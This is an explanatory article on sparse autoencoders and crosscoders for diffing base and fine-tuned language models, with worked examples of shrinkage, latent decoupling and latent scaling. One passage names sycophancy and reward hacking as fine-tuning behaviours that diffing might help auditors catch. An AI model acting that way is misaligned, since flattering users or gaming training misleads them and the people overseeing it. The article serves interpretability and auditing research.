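# Comparing language models with sparse autoencoders and crosscoders, and the limits of the method

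## What are sparse autoencoders and model diffing?

Model diffing is the study of how two language models differ internally. Usually one is a base model, which has learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. The other is a fine-tuned version, which is the same model after its developer has trained it further, for instance to hold a conversation. Their output shows that they behave differently, and model diffing looks for what changed inside the model.

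One family of methods compares language models using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that breaks a model's internal state down into a short list of components. Many of these components match something a person can name, such as a landmark or a kind of programming error. Researchers train an SAE or a related network on the models' internal states, then look for components that appear in only one of the models.

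### Activations, layers and fine-tuning

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. For each token, the model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The vector for a given token at a given layer is an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that researchers often use for this work, an activation has 2,304 numbers; in large models it can have tens of thousands.

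Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, but normally leaves its architecture alone. A base model and its fine-tuned version, given the same text, therefore produce vectors of the same length at every layer and token. But a researcher learns very little by comparing these vectors number by number. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and rotating the weights to match, would give a model that behaves identically even though every number in its vectors is different.

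Rotation preserves the relations between directions, and most work in this area assumes that directions carry meaning. Under this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A familiar example comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

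### Superposition

Gemma 2 2B's residual stream can hold only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, and the model presumably represents more than 2,304 concepts. The stream gets more crowded with depth, because the output of every earlier layer has to go through it. Elhage and colleagues estimate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons (single units of computation) as the stream has dimensions.

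The superposition hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces have room for many such directions, but using them causes interference. When one concept is present, the activation looks slightly as if others were present too. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out when storing extra concepts is worth this interference. They trained a tiny network to squeeze five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it began to store the others as well.

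A two-dimensional example shows why it matters that features are rarely active. Suppose five features have directions spaced evenly around a circle, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart. A feature active at strength 1 then also produces a value of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along the other two. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, removes the −0.81s. Subtracting a small constant before applying the ReLU removes the 0.31s too. This filtering fails when several features are active at once and their unwanted values add up, which seldom happens if each feature is rarely active.

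This demonstration used toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. If something like it does hold in real networks, neurons are the wrong place to look for concepts, and researchers need a way to find the directions.

### The sparse autoencoder

Because of superposition, that search becomes a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning, in which the goal is to find a dictionary of directions such that each vector in a large set is a sum of just a few of them. Work on this problem dates from the 1990s. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the residual stream of small models, and Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The word "feature" has since come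 to mean both the concept and the dictionary unit that is supposed to capture it, so "latent" is the clearer name for the unit.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues then trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Their sparse autoencoders have an encoder, a decoder and a loss.

The encoder computes how active each latent is on an activation x. Latent i has a vector eᵢ and a constant cᵢ, and its value is

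fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The decoder rebuilds the activation. Each latent has a decoder vector dᵢ, the direction it stands for, and the reconstruction x̂ adds these up in proportion to the latents' values, plus a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a very large number of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

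The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the total strength of the active latents, weighted by the constant λ. The penalty makes the autoencoder sparse. Without it, a dictionary with more latents than dimensions could reconstruct every activation perfectly while spreading it over thousands of latents, and the result would not help us interpret the activations.

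The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder vector, because otherwise the autoencoder could halve every latent's value, double every decoder vector, and get the same reconstruction with half the penalty. *Towards monosemanticity* prevented this by fixing all decoder vectors at length 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) dropped that constraint and put the length into the penalty instead, which the team believed was its most important improvement. Recent papers still use the basic method. *Follow the Features* (2026) defines an SAE by squared error plus an L1 penalty, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same encoder and decoder.

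The language model is already trained, and its weights stay frozen while the autoencoder learns, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. The researcher runs a large body of text through the model, stores the activations from one layer, and trains the autoencoder on the stored vectors. The loss measures only the distance between these vectors and their reconstructions, so it can penalize a large error that has no effect on the model's output more than a small one that completely changes the next word. Anthropic writes that ordinary dictionary learning "ignores gradients and weights", and many of the method's later problems come from this.

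### A worked example, and shrinkage

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and a dictionary has three directions, each of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) can be reconstructed exactly in more than one way. For example, a reconstruction can use the first two directions at strengths 3 and 4, or the third alone at strength 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

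Both have zero error, so the choice depends on the sparsity term. The L1 penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single latent. The number of active latents, known as L0, is 2 for the pair and 1 for the single latent. The single latent has the lower penalty either way, and it is chosen only for that reason. The vector (3, 4) alone doesn't show whether the model was handling one concept or two.

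The L1 penalty also has a side effect. Suppose training has settled on the single latent, and let f be its value. The reconstruction then falls short of (3, 4) by a distance of 5 − f, and the loss is

(5 − f)² + λf

Setting the derivative, −2(5 − f) + λ, to zero gives f = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at f = 4.5, where it is 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75. The perfect reconstruction at f = 5 has a loss of 5. So the autoencoder learns to underestimate the latent's activation. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call this effect shrinkage and designed an SAE variant to avoid it.

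The cut is λ/2 however strong the concept is. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 5 loses a tenth of its value, one of strength 1 loses half, and one of strength 0.5 or less disappears from the reconstruction.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived this result and tested it on Pythia-70m, a very small open model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions had on average less than 90% of the length of the original activations. Retraining only the decoder and a scaling factor for each latent, with no sparsity penalty, reduced the squared error by about 9% and the damage that the reconstructions did to the model's text prediction by about 24%. How much a latent shrank also depended a good deal on how often it was active, although the simple derivation implies that this should make no difference.

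### Other ways to enforce sparsity

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its average L0, the number of latents active on a token, and by the fraction of variance it explains. The latter is 1 minus the ratio of the autoencoder's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. Improving one measure tends to worsen the other. In Anthropic's tests on a four-layer model, raising the sparsity penalty λ from 2 to 10 cut the average L0 from 82 to 9 but raised the normalised error from 0.10 to 0.25. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 latents on an average token, out of a million or more, and explained at least 65% of the variance.

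L1 is used in place of L0 because training works by following slopes, and a count has no slope to follow. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, introduced a TopK autoencoder that doesn't need the L1 penalty. It keeps the k largest latents on each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped activating. In the example above, with k = 1, the single latent stays at its full strength of 5 because no penalty pulls it down. To check this in practice, Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the set of active latents, then searched for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. For the L1 autoencoders, these values were on average higher than the encoder's, as expected from shrinkage, but for TopK they were not.

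TopK uses exactly k latents for every token, even when fewer would be enough. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to the whole batch instead. With a batch of 4,096 activations and k = 32, the autoencoder keeps the 131,072 largest values in the batch. The average L0 is still 32, but some activations used a single latent and others more than 80. Many of those at the low end came from the marker that opens every text, which carries very little information. After training there is no batch to compare against, so the autoencoder uses a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest values it kept during training.

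JumpReLU, another variant, learns a separate threshold for each latent. *LangFIR* (2026) lists it with L1 and TopK as one of the usual options. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity level they tried. But when they fed the reconstructions back into the model, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU only at the lowest level, k = 16.

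### How researchers read and test latents

Training produces a list of directions without labels. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers first collect the passages on which it is most active. For one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, these were nearly all mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. There can be millions of latents, too many for people to review, so a second language model usually writes and grades the descriptions. For a few chosen latents, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activating passages per latent on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). Passages that activated a latent strongly scored high, while those that activated it weakly fit the description less well. For example, the bridge latent was also slightly active on other San Francisco landmarks. They also checked whether latents simply duplicated individual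 neurons. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

Descriptions of this kind can be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" received a high automated score, although it covers far more text than the latent responds to. It is hard to measure how often a latent is inactive on text that fits its description, and Templeton and colleagues said they had no rigorous way of doing so at scale.

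Even a perfect description of a latent would only establish what it responds to. Testing whether the latent affects the model requires intervening on it, and there are three standard ways to do this.

Steering adds a direction to the model's activations, or subtracts it, as the model runs. Templeton and colleagues did this by forcing a latent to a chosen value. When they set the bridge latent to ten times its observed maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another latent was active on mistakes in computer code, such as a misspelt variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When they forced it high on correct code, the model produced a message reporting an error that did not exist. When they forced it strongly negative on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have had without the bug.

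Ablation removes a latent's contribution by setting it to zero. Anthropic found that zeroing or doubling latents in a four-layer model hurt the model's predictions significantly more than expected by chance. Gao and colleagues found that removing a latent from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible next tokens, compared with 60% for removing a single coordinate of the residual stream.

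Patching replaces an activation in one run with one taken or built from another run. Replacing the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction tests the whole dictionary at once. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The more common score compares the result with setting the activation to zero, and the same dictionary gets 98.2% on it. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

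Patching also works between models. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, ran a base model's activations through the later layers of its chat version, added latents that seemed specific to the chat model, and measured how much closer the output came to the real chat model's. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the next token t:

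KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical, and grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that P makes likely. If P puts 90% on one token and 10% on another, and Q puts 50% on each, the divergence is 0.37 with natural logarithms. The order matters, since swapping P and Q gives 0.51.

### Why compare two models?

In programming, a "diff" lists the lines that changed between two versions of a file. A reviewer reads the diff and trusts that the rest is unchanged. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea of diffing neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. The hope was that an auditor could focus on how a model had changed since its last deployed version, instead of having to understand the whole model from scratch each time.

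Fine-tuning is the obvious change to audit. It makes a model useful as an assistant, and Dumas and colleagues note that many of the behaviours people worry about emerge at this stage, including sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the task as intended). They ask whether model diffing could have caught the sycophantic update that OpenAI released in 2025. They also concede that base models may show the same behaviours, in which case fine-tuning changes how often the behaviours occur and what triggers them.

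Model diffing is only attractive if the diff is short. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue that it should be, because fine-tuning typically uses far less computation than the original training. Lindsey and colleagues cite some support for this from Kissane and others, who found that SAEs trained on a base model mostly still worked on its fine-tuned versions, as expected if most of the directions had not changed. But Minder and colleagues also say there is no conclusive evidence for the common view that fine-tuning mainly repurposes abilities the base model already had. Their argument is also weaker for models that use a larger share of their training computation in the later stages.

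Even if fine-tuning makes few changes, they are hard to find by training a separate SAE on each model. The latents in the two dictionaries have no built-in correspondence, and chance differences in training make them harder to match. A latent that appears in only one dictionary might represent something fine-tuning added, or a direction the other SAE failed to learn by chance. Lindsey and colleagues proposed the crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both models at once, to avoid this matching problem.

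## How does a crosscoder compare two models?

A crosscoder describes the activations of both models with one shared set of latents. Each latent has a single value on a given token but a separate decoder vector for each model. If one of these vectors is close to zero, the latent helps to rebuild only the other model's activations, and researchers treat it as a candidate for something that fine-tuning added or removed.

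### One code, two decoders

To train a crosscoder, a researcher runs the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned model, and stores both activations for every token at the same layer. Call the base activation x and the fine-tuned one x′. Latent i has an encoder vector for each model, eᵢ and eᵢ′, and the crosscoder adds up what they detect before applying a single ReLU:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + eᵢ′ · x′ + cᵢ)

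Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the shared values:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ  and  x̂′ = b′ + Σ fᵢ dᵢ′

The loss adds the squared errors for the two models, plus a sparsity penalty:

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖x′ − x̂′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖)

Suppose the base activation on some token is (3, 4) and the fine-tuned activation is (3, 6). A crosscoder can reconstruct both with two latents. The first has the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) in both models and a value of 5, which gives (3, 4) in each. The second has a value of 2, a base decoder vector of (0, 0) and a fine-tuned decoder vector of (0, 1). It adds (0, 2) to the fine-tuned reconstruction and nothing to the base one, so it accounts for the difference between the two activations.

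The crosscoder's encoder takes activations from both models as input. A latent that contributes only to the fine-tuned model's reconstruction may be active partly because of the base model's activation, so "exclusive" describes only the latent's role in the decoder.

In a crosscoder, a concept counts as the same in two models if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction differs. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Yun and others, who fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a model and treated a concept as the same wherever it had the same direction.

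### Why the penalty adds the two lengths separately

Training an ordinary SAE on the two activations joined end to end, a vector of 4,608 numbers for Gemma 2 2B, would give nearly the same result. The encoder, decoder and reconstruction error would be identical, and only the penalty would differ. The ordinary SAE would treat a latent's two decoder vectors as one long vector and penalize its length, √(‖dᵢ‖² + ‖dᵢ′‖²), while the crosscoder penalizes the sum of the two separate lengths, ‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖.

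A latent might have a fine-tuned decoder vector of length 1 and a base decoder vector of length 0.1, perhaps because it happens to correlate slightly with something in the base model. The separate penalty is then 1.1 per unit of activity, and removing the short vector lowers it by 0.1. The vectors' joint length is 1.005, so removing the short one lowers the joint penalty by only 0.005. The separate penalty therefore creates about twenty times as much pressure to shrink the short vector to zero, while under the joint penalty a tiny improvement in reconstruction is enough to keep it.

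The joint penalty also favors shared latents. A latent with length 1 in both models adds 1.41 to it, while two exclusive latents doing the same job add 2. Under the separate penalty both arrangements add 2, which is one source of false exclusive latents. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues state in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from Anthropic, that adding the norms separately encourages exclusive latents and that computing one norm over both models does not produce them. Lindsey and colleagues used the separate version throughout, although they found that the joint version gives a better trade-off between squared error and the number of active latents. They recommend the joint version only when there is no need to find latents specific to one layer or model, or to compare the loss with that of separate SAEs.

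Training a standard crosscoder can encourage latents to be exclusive to one model, but does not enforce it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that no rule during training assigns latents to one model or the other. The researcher sorts them afterwards by comparing the lengths of each latent's decoder vectors for the two models.

### The relative decoder norm

The measure for this sorting is the relative decoder norm, a number from 0 to 1. Two formulas are in use. The simpler one is the fine-tuned model's share of the total length:

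‖dᵢ′‖ / (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖)

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) still uses this version. Minder and colleagues instead divide the difference between the lengths by the longer of the two:

½ (1 + (‖dᵢ′‖ − ‖dᵢ‖) / max(‖dᵢ‖, ‖dᵢ′‖))

Both formulas give 0.5 when the lengths are equal, 1 when the base vector is zero and 0 when the fine-tuned vector is zero. They differ in between. For example, a latent with length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.5 in the base model scores 0.67 on the first and 0.75 on the second.

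| Length in base model | Length in fine-tuned model | Share of the sum | Max-based version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

So a cutoff means little without its formula. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if it scores at least 0.9 on the max-based version, which means the base vector can be at most a fifth as long as the chat vector. With the share of the sum, the same cutoff would limit it to a ninth. The direction of the scale also varies. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, latents specific to the base model score 1.

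The length of each model's activation vectors also affects the scores. Minder and colleagues found that Gemma's chat model has longer activations than its base model, which moved the whole distribution of scores towards the chat end. One remedy is to rescale each model's activations to the same average length before training the crosscoder.

### The first comparison, on Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The relative norms formed three distinct clusters: latents specific to the base model, latents specific to the fine-tuned model, and shared latents around the middle. A smooth spread between 0 and 1 would be expected if fine-tuning changed the strength of many concepts a little. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents,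 together about 1% of the dictionary, which looked like the short diff that the method needs.

Some of the exclusive latents made sense. Lindsey and colleagues noticed several latents specific to the base model for conversations with an assistant that behaves unlike Claude, including one for dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. Such a latent would be more useful to a base model, which has to predict whatever dialogue turns up on the web, than to a model trained to play one particular assistant.

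But Lindsey and colleagues said that they had cherry-picked these examples and that most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. They often found clear latents when they started from a token of interest and inspected the ones active on it, but they called the overall picture mixed. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later reported the same difficulty in smaller models of the same kind, where exclusive latents were active unusually often and on seemingly unrelated text. This is a serious limitation for an auditor, because a diff saves work only if someone can interpret the latents in it.

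A shared latent may mean different things in the two models. The usual check is the cosine similarity of its two decoder vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The two vectors were closely aligned for almost all shared latents, but for a few thousand the similarity was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an existing concept in a new way in these cases, but did not investigate further.

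These misaligned latents are about as numerous as one model's exclusive latents, but a search by relative norm misses them because their lengths in the two models are similar. They may also be easier to understand. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that these latents often respond to a specific context, and commonly to a single token. The researchers also built a toy version of the problem, with artificial activations for two models made from a known set of shared and exclusive concepts. The crosscoder recovered the three clusters, and cosine similarities fell as the researchers rotated a shared concept's direction further between the two models. This supports interpreting a misaligned latent as a concept that both models have but use differently, at least for data built to have this structure.

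### Layers and model sizes

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder mainly to study layers within a single model. A concept often stays in the residual stream for many layers, and a separate SAE at each layer has to learn it again. In one of their hypothetical examples, separate SAEs need 13 latents for three concepts that persist over several layers, while an ideal crosscoder needs three.

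One experiment on an 18-layer model compared a single crosscoder covering every layer with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a much lower loss. But it used compute less efficiently, and at large compute budgets it needed about twice as much training to match the loss of the separate SAEs. Most of its latents were strongest at one layer and faded, often gradually, in the layers before and after. Their directions also changed considerably from layer to layer, even where the latents stayed strong, so a method that required a fixed direction would have split many of them into separate latents.

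The same design extends to several models at once. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, which gave every latent 30 decoder norms. To find groups of layers that tended to share latents, they used a technique that breaks a table of positive numbers into a few recurring patterns. With four patterns, one covered the early layers of all three models, another covered the later layers, and the other two covered the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. They took this as a sign that larger models form qualitatively new representations in their middle layers, though they had not yet examined the latents responsible.

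### The replication on Gemma 2 2B

Nobody outside Anthropic could inspect the Sonnet crosscoder, because neither the model nor its base version is public. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and released the result. Their crosscoder was much smaller, with 16,384 latents on the middle layer. They trained it on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile, a large public text collection, and half from a million logged chatbot conversations. Their code, *crosscoder model diff replication*, rescales both models' activations to the same average length and uses the share-of-the-sum formula.

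The crosscoder used an average of 81 latents per token and explained about 77% of the variance in both models. Replacing activations with its reconstructions avoided 95% of the increase in prediction loss caused by zeroing them, which is a lenient baseline. The replacement still raised the loss by 0.49 in the base model and 0.45 in the chat model. Kissane and colleagues judged this good enough for research but saw a lot of room for improvement.

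The main results replicated. The norms formed the same three clusters, nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, and a few had low or negative alignment. The individual latents were also familiar. One shared latent was active at the end of acronyms in parentheses and made a closing parenthesis more likely in both models. A chat-specific latent seemed to be active at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply, and a base-specific one when the assistant started to answer. Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of latents and picked the most interesting. They too found that the base-specific latents were often hard to understand.

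Sonnet and its base model had roughly equal numbers of exclusive latents, while Gemma had about 225 specific to the chat model and only about 60 specific to the base model. Minder and colleagues later counted the latents in the same Gemma crosscoder with their max-based formula and got 265 and 98, so the chat model still had far more. The dictionary had not changed, so the two counts differ only because the teams used different measures and cutoffs.

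Kissane and colleagues did not know whether the imbalance came from Gemma or from their training setup. Their chat format may have affected it. They marked conversation turns with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" because Gemma's official markers often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues found that many chat-specific latents respond mainly to the official markers, and suggest that leaving out these markers helps explain why the replication found so few of those latents. If so, the true imbalance is larger than the replication measured.

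The equal numbers of exclusive latents in Anthropic's models are harder to explain. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw this balance consistently, and found that the two models' interpretable exclusive latents were active in similar contexts. In their first toy model, the numbers instead followed the true proportions. An excess of chat transcripts in the training data did not seem to be the cause either, because removing the transcripts cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left them balanced between the two models.

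A second toy model did reproduce it. In this one, the two models being compared had exactly the same concepts but did not always use them at the same time. Concepts that were rarely active in both models together appeared as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. If this happens in real models, a pair of exclusive latents could stand for one concept that both models have but use on different occasions. The two Gemma latents around the start of the assistant's reply might be an example, although no one has shown that they are.

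### From a zero norm to an absent concept

To read a crosscoder as a diff, we have to assume that a concept is missing from a model if its decoder vector for that model is zero. Minder and colleagues observe that only the reverse inference is safe. If a concept is missing from the base model, the base decoder vector has nothing to reconstruct, and the penalty will shrink it to zero. But the vector can reach zero for other reasons. A reader of the Gemma replication suggested that if fine-tuning made a concept active on every token, the crosscoder could fold it into the chat model's constant vector b′, which is not penalized. The concept would then look specific to the base model even though the chat model used it on every token.

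The inference therefore has to be checked against the activations. *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), a second Gemma 2 2B replication from the MATS research training programme, made an early attempt. For each latent, the researchers fitted the multiplier at which it best helped to reconstruct the base model's activations, and called the negative logarithm of that multiplier "base uselessness". A latent that is absent from the base model should have a multiplier near zero and so a high score. The latents that scored above 4 seemed very interpretable, as one would expect if at least some of the uninterpretable latents were never exclusive to the chat model.

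## Why do crosscoders report differences that are not there?

Most of the known false differences come from the L1 penalty. It can shrink a latent's base decoder vector to zero even though the base model has the concept. It can also lead the crosscoder to split one shared concept into two latents, each exclusive to one model, because the split doesn't increase the penalty. Minder and colleagues called these effects complete shrinkage and latent decoupling, and devised a test for both. In their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, about two thirds of the latents that looked specific to the chat model were also present in the base model. In a crosscoder they trained with BatchTopK instead, this was true of only one such latent out of 134.

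### Complete shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes an SAE underestimate how strongly its latents activate, by λ/2 in the simplest case. In a crosscoder, this shrinkage applies to each model separately, so a concept that both models have can appear to be in only one.

Suppose that a concept, whenever it is present, adds a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activation and a vector of length 0.4 to the base model's. Let a and b be the lengths that the crosscoder gives it in the two reconstructions. Under the loss that Lindsey and colleagues used, the part that depends on this concept is

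(2 − a)² + (0.4 − b)² + λ(a + b)

With λ = 1, the best value of a is 1.5. The same calculation for b gives 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, but a length can't be negative, so the best b is 0. Removing the base vector lowers the penalty by 0.4 and raises the squared error by only 0.16. The latent then has a relative decoder norm of 1, which suggests that the base model lacks the concept.

In this example the base model has the concept at only a fifth of the chat model's strength, so "chat-only" is not far wrong. Without the cut, the relative norm would be 0.9, just inside the chat-only range. The result is more misleading for weaker concepts, because the cut is the same size for every concept. A concept that contributes 1 to the chat activation and 0.45 to the base activation is cut to 0.5 and 0, so its relative norm is again 1, even though the base model has it at almost half the chat model's strength.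 Without the cut, the relative norm would be about 0.78, well outside the chat-only range.

### Latent decoupling

Decoupling can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models, because the L1 penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two latents that each represent the concept in only one model.

One reason a crosscoder might learn two exclusive latents for a concept, when a single shared latent would otherwise tie with them, is that the two models may not use the concept on exactly the same tokens. Suppose all decoder vectors have length 1, and the concept is active at strength 1 on 60 tokens in both models, on another 20 only in the chat model, and on another 20 only in the base model. The clearest description uses three latents, with a shared one for the 60 tokens and an exclusive one for each group of 20. But two exclusive latents are enough if one is active on all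 80 of the chat model's tokens and the other on all 80 of the base model's.

| | Three latents | Two exclusive latents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Total L1 penalty (times λ) | 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 80 + 80 = 160 |
| Total number of active latents | 60 + 20 + 20 = 100 | 80 + 80 = 160 |
| Places used in the dictionary | 3 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is the same either way, and the two-latent version leaves room in the dictionary for something else. But its "chat-only" latent is truly chat-only on just 20 of its 80 tokens. This may also explain why, in Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' second toy model, concepts that the two models used at different times came out as exclusive latents in equal numbers.

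Minder and colleagues searched their L1 crosscoder for twins by comparing the chat decoder vectors of chat-only latents with the base decoder vectors of base-only latents. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They then checked how often one latent in a pair was strongly active while the other was weak or inactive. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents mostly responded to different contexts, and in some they almost never overlapped. In other pairs the latents overlapped a lot, as decoupling predicts.

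Only about 3% of the 3,176 chat-only latents had such a twin. But decoupling can happen without an exact twin, because several base latents can together reconstruct a concept. Detecting these cases requires a test that doesn't depend on finding a matching latent.

### Latent scaling

The test, called latent scaling, measures how much of the latent's chat direction is present in each model's activations when the latent is active, without using the base decoder vector.

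For one latent, let f(t) be its value on token t, d′ its chat decoder vector, and y(t) the vector to be explained. Latent scaling finds the multiplier β that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖y(t) − β f(t) d′‖²

Expanding the square gives

Σ ‖y(t)‖² − 2β Σ f(t) (d′ · y(t)) + β² ‖d′‖² Σ f(t)²

and setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σ f(t) (d′ · y(t)) / (‖d′‖² Σ f(t)²)

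The researcher computes β once with the base model's activations as y and once with the chat model's, then divides the first by the second. The denominators are identical and cancel, so the ratio compares how far the two models' activations extend along d′, with more weight on tokens where the latent is more active. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. The ratio is 0.4/2 = 0.2 in the first shrinkage example and 0.45 in the second.

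The "base uselessness" score in the earlier MATS replication used only the base model's multiplier. Dividing this by the chat model's multiplier helps because directions in superposition are not quite perpendicular, so even a truly chat-specific latent can match the base activations slightly. The ratio shows how large that match is relative to the latent's match with the chat activations.

Minder and colleagues also worked out what β means in a simple case, where a latent is either on or off and the concept is either absent or present at strength α. Then β is α times the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active. So a ratio of 0.5 could mean that the base model always has the concept at half strength, or has it at full strength half the time.

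To tell shrinkage from decoupling, they repeated the fit on two parts of the activations. Fitting β to the two models' reconstruction errors gives the error ratio, and fitting it to their reconstructions gives the reconstruction ratio. If a latent's base vector has shrunk to zero, the concept remains in the base model's error. If the concept has decoupled, other latents rebuild it, so it appears in the base model's reconstruction.

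Minder and colleagues leave the tested latent out of both reconstructions before computing the error ratio. With the latent included, the errors in the first shrinkage example are 0.4 in the base model and 0.5 in the chat model, a ratio of 0.8. But the chat error of 0.5 is only the part that the penalty cut off, so it doesn't measure how strongly the chat model has the concept. With the latent left out, the errors are the full contributions of 0.4 and 2, and the ratio is 0.2.

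The table gives the ratios for some idealised cases, in which no other latents interfere and the decoupled twins rebuild the concept perfectly.

| Case | Overall ratio | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only in the chat model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinkage, contributions of 2 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Shrinkage, contributions of 1 and 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Decoupling, always active together | 1 | 0 | 1 |
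| Shared latent, equally strong in both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The first shrinkage example is exactly on the limit, so it fails, and the second clearly fails.

### Replacing L1 with BatchTopK

A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on decoder length. It ranks latents by their value times the sum of their two decoder lengths and keeps the highest-ranked ones across the batch. Without a penalty to shrink it, the base vector can settle at the length that best reconstructs the base activations. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because it limits the number of active latents. In the example above, the two exclusive latents use 160 activations, while the three-latent version uses 100.

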